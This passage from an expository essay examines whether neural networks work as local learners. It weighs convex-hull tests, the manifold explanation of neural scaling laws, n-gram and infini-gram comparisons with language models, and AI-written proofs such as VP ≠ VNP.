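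The reply shows that the answer depends on the coordinates. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to lie between others. They used eight popular methods to draw all the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. The pictures placed many corners among the others, although no corner of the cube is inside the hull of the rest. An autoencoder also distorts space, so Bonnasse-Gahot's count doesn't describe the 128-dimensional layer itself.

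His second finding is more useful. In the 16-unit space, where some test images fell inside the hull and others outside, distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers better than hull membership did. The effect of distance was usually stronger in better networks, while hull membership had no reliable effect. The exception was a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which classified badly and showed this pattern under only some distance measures.

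A local average would make more errors on test images far from the training images, but so would other methods. Training gathers images of each class into a cluster, and the network's last layer separates the clusters with flat boundaries. A test image that lands between clusters is far from most training images and close to a boundary, so it is more likely to be misclassified, even though the last layer never compares it with any training image.

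### Scaling laws and the surface on which data lie

A third sign of local prediction would be an error that falls as the nearest training example gets closer. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, use this idea to explain scaling laws, the power laws by which a network's loss often falls as its data or its size grows. They assume that the data lie on a surface, or manifold, of dimension $d$ and that the labels contain no noise. With $n$ training examples, the argument runs:

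1. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$.
2. A large enough network fits every training label, so its error is zero at each example.
3. Between examples, the network's output is close to a straight line, which misses a smooth target by an amount proportional to the square of the distance.
4. The squared loss squares this again, so it falls as the fourth power of the distance, or $n^{-4/d}$.

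Bahri and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, $n^{-1/d}$, but expect the network's loss typically to fall as $n^{-4/d}$. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training point would have an error proportional to the distance to that point, so its loss would fall as $n^{-2/d}$. With $d=8$, halving the loss takes 4 times as much data at the network's expected rate and 16 times as much with the copying rule.

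Bahri and colleagues tested the prediction by training one network on labels generated by another, which let them choose $d$. The exponents closely matched $4/d$. In this setting networks are local learners, but they do better than copying the nearest example's label because they also capture the slope between examples. On real image data sets, Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship as "less clear". Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly changed the exponent, while merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones had no visible effect on it. Both findings fit the idea that the exponent depends on the inputs and not on the labels.

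The account doesn't require feature learning. Bahri and colleagues derive similar power laws for kernel machines, where the exponent depends on how quickly the kernel's strength falls as patterns get wigglier. But they also found that trained features gave noticeably better scaling than random ones. Vyas and colleagues found a similar advantage for a trained network on photographs of dogs and horses. If the exponent were $4/d$, their results for the same photographs would imply a dimension of 13 with the trained network, and 19 and 22 with the two fixed kernels. This conversion is rough because they measured classification error, not loss. But since the exponent changes with the learner, it can't depend on the data alone.

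Researchers have since used the account in three fields and disputed it in others. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) applies it to networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, where physicists know the number of independent variables in advance. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) infers from a fitted exponent of 0.54 that molecular data has a low dimension, which would be about 7.4 under the $4/d$ rule. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) finds an earlier version of the theory convincing and uses it to explain why language models improve slowly with scale.

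These inferred dimensions are fragile. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) divides 2 by the exponent where the chemistry paper divides 4, so the same exponent would give half the dimension. It advises treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates, since a measured exponent also reflects how well the network was trained. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) shows that an inferred dimension can be meaningless. Modular addition has no smooth surface of inputs, so its intrinsic dimension is undefined, yet standard estimators return a plausible value. The fitted scaling exponent also changes by half as the modulus changes, which the theory does not predict.

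Text is the hardest case for the manifold account because it consists of separate symbols. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trains transformers on random walks through networks of linked points, which also have no obvious surface, and still finds power laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead explains the exponent with two measurable properties of language. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that exponents hardly depend on the data at all, which would rule out a formula based on dimension. This is still a hypothesis, and image noise changes the exponent, which is evidence against applying the hypothesis to image classifiers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three competing explanations. The manifold account therefore has good support where the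 inputs vary smoothly in a known number of directions, but little support for other inputs.

### Matching text word by word

An $n$-gram model is a simple equivalent of nearest neighbours for language. It looks up the last $n-1$ words of a text in a large collection and counts which words followed them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A model with $n=3$ uses only "city in", which leaves out "London", the word that matters. A large enough $n$ includes "London", but the longer phrase may not appear in the collection.

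Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on the length of the matched text. Their method finds the longest ending of the text that occurs in the collection and predicts what comes next from what followed it there. It matches the literal text, unlike the nearest-neighbour language models that compare a transformer's internal vectors. The collection had 360 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts.

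The longest match correctly predicted 47% of the next tokens in human-written documents, against 29% for a 5-gram model. Accuracy rose above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long, but matches that long are rare. For half the tokens, the longest match was no more than six tokens, even in a collection of that size. The method was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, and poor at choosing the first token of a name, which usually depends on the meaning of the passage.

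Mixing these predictions into Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, lowered its perplexity on test documents from 4.65 to 3.95 with a collection of 1.8 trillion tokens, so the matches contain information that the network lacks. But in preliminary tests of open-ended writing, mixing could make the text worse, because the matching method sometimes proposed an irrelevant word and the text then went off topic. *The COUNT* (2026) instead feeds the most frequent continuations into a network as an extra input, so the network can still weigh them against the rest of the text.

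Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well approximate matching predicts a language model's output, rather than the text itself. Each of his rules keeps some of the last seven tokens, drops others and replaces others with wildcards that match any token. For "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed phrases of the form "the ___ dog". For each prediction by a transformer, he chose the rule whose counts came closest to it. That rule's top word matched the transformer's 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

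These figures overstate how well the rules match the transformer, because Nguyen chose among hundreds of them after seeing the transformer's answer. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest exact match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer about 57% of the time on the children's stories. To choose the right rule for each text in advance, a model would need some way of judging which words matter, which the counts don't provide.

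Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this relationship through training. They tested 1,418 saved versions of language models, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on sentences absent from the training data. They tried to predict the probability each model assigned to a word from the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words.

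Michaelov and colleagues counted sequences of at most five words. Early in training, these counts accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log probabilities. The share then fell, most of all for the largest models, but never below half. During the same period, the largest models overtook the smaller ones on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Short sequences therefore describe a model best early in training, before it does well on other tasks. Because the counts stopped at five words, part of the decline could come from models matching longer sequences.

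Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found the same trend with size. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People suggested "hive", "swarm" and "wasp", but a 5-gram model uses only the last four words, which don't mention bees. The rank correlation between 5-gram scores and a language model's probabilities was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The larger models also agreed better with the human answers. Their largest model is tiny by late-2026 standards, and the trend suggests that short matches describe current models less well, though nobody in this line of work has measured that.

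### Similar answers from different mechanisms

Comparing behaviour can rule out a mechanism. An interpolating WideResNet copies label noise, which averaging over many neighbours wouldn't do, so the network doesn't work that way. The predictions of large language models differ from those based on five-word counts, so the models can't rely on those counts alone.

Comparing outputs can't show which mechanism a model uses when several mechanisms would give the same answers. One-nearest-neighbour rules, kernel machines and decision trees all reproduce noise in their training data, though they reach their answers in different ways. Modular addition is an even clearer example, because a lookup table of every sum gives the same answers as the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. They had to examine the transformer's weights and activations to find out how it worked.

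Nguyen makes a related distinction between describing a prediction and explaining it. Finding a rule afterwards that gives the transformer's answer only describes the prediction. Explaining it would require stating in advance which rule will apply to a new text, and why. Studies of the internal components of language models do support a limited role for matching. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Elena Voita and others, who found neurons that respond to a small number of specific word sequences, and by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, who found parts of a transformer that predict each word from the one before it. These results show that some components do something like counting, but not how much of the whole model's behaviour comes from them.

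### Predictions far from any training example

Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that common networks have difficulty beyond a small area around their training data, in line with experiments going back to 1992. Hasson and colleagues' sine-curve network is a simple example. People often draw a stronger conclusion from such results, that a learner which fits its training data can only fill in between known cases.

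Recent mathematics contradicts that stronger claim. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is about the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a two-by-two table, it is $ad+bc$ instead of $ad-bc$. Determinants are easy to compute, but the proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs have versions written for the proof checker Lean.

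No earlier text contained a proof, so a rule that continues a text from its closest match had nothing to copy. Another result is even harder to explain as an average of the literature. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many published results had relied on the hypothesis, so a learner that simply reproduced the prevailing view in its training texts would have reproduced the hypothesis too.

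We can't tell from the proofs how the models found them. A proof is a long chain of steps, and each step may resemble one in an earlier proof even if the whole proof resembles no earlier one. Similarly, the composed functions in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem are easier to learn step by step. A system can also try many arguments and discard those that a checker rejects. The results are therefore compatible with a learner that is local in its individual steps.

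The theorems about averaging also don't cover them, since an open problem does not come from the same distribution as the training examples. A large language model is also not strictly an interpolating learner, since it doesn't reproduce every word of its training text.

A local account of the individual steps would still need a suitable measure of similarity. Two proofs can take the same step with different symbols and objects, and comparing their literal text would not show the resemblance. Exact matches in ordinary documents extend only about six tokens, so the steps could be close to earlier ones only under a similarity measure that the model had learned.
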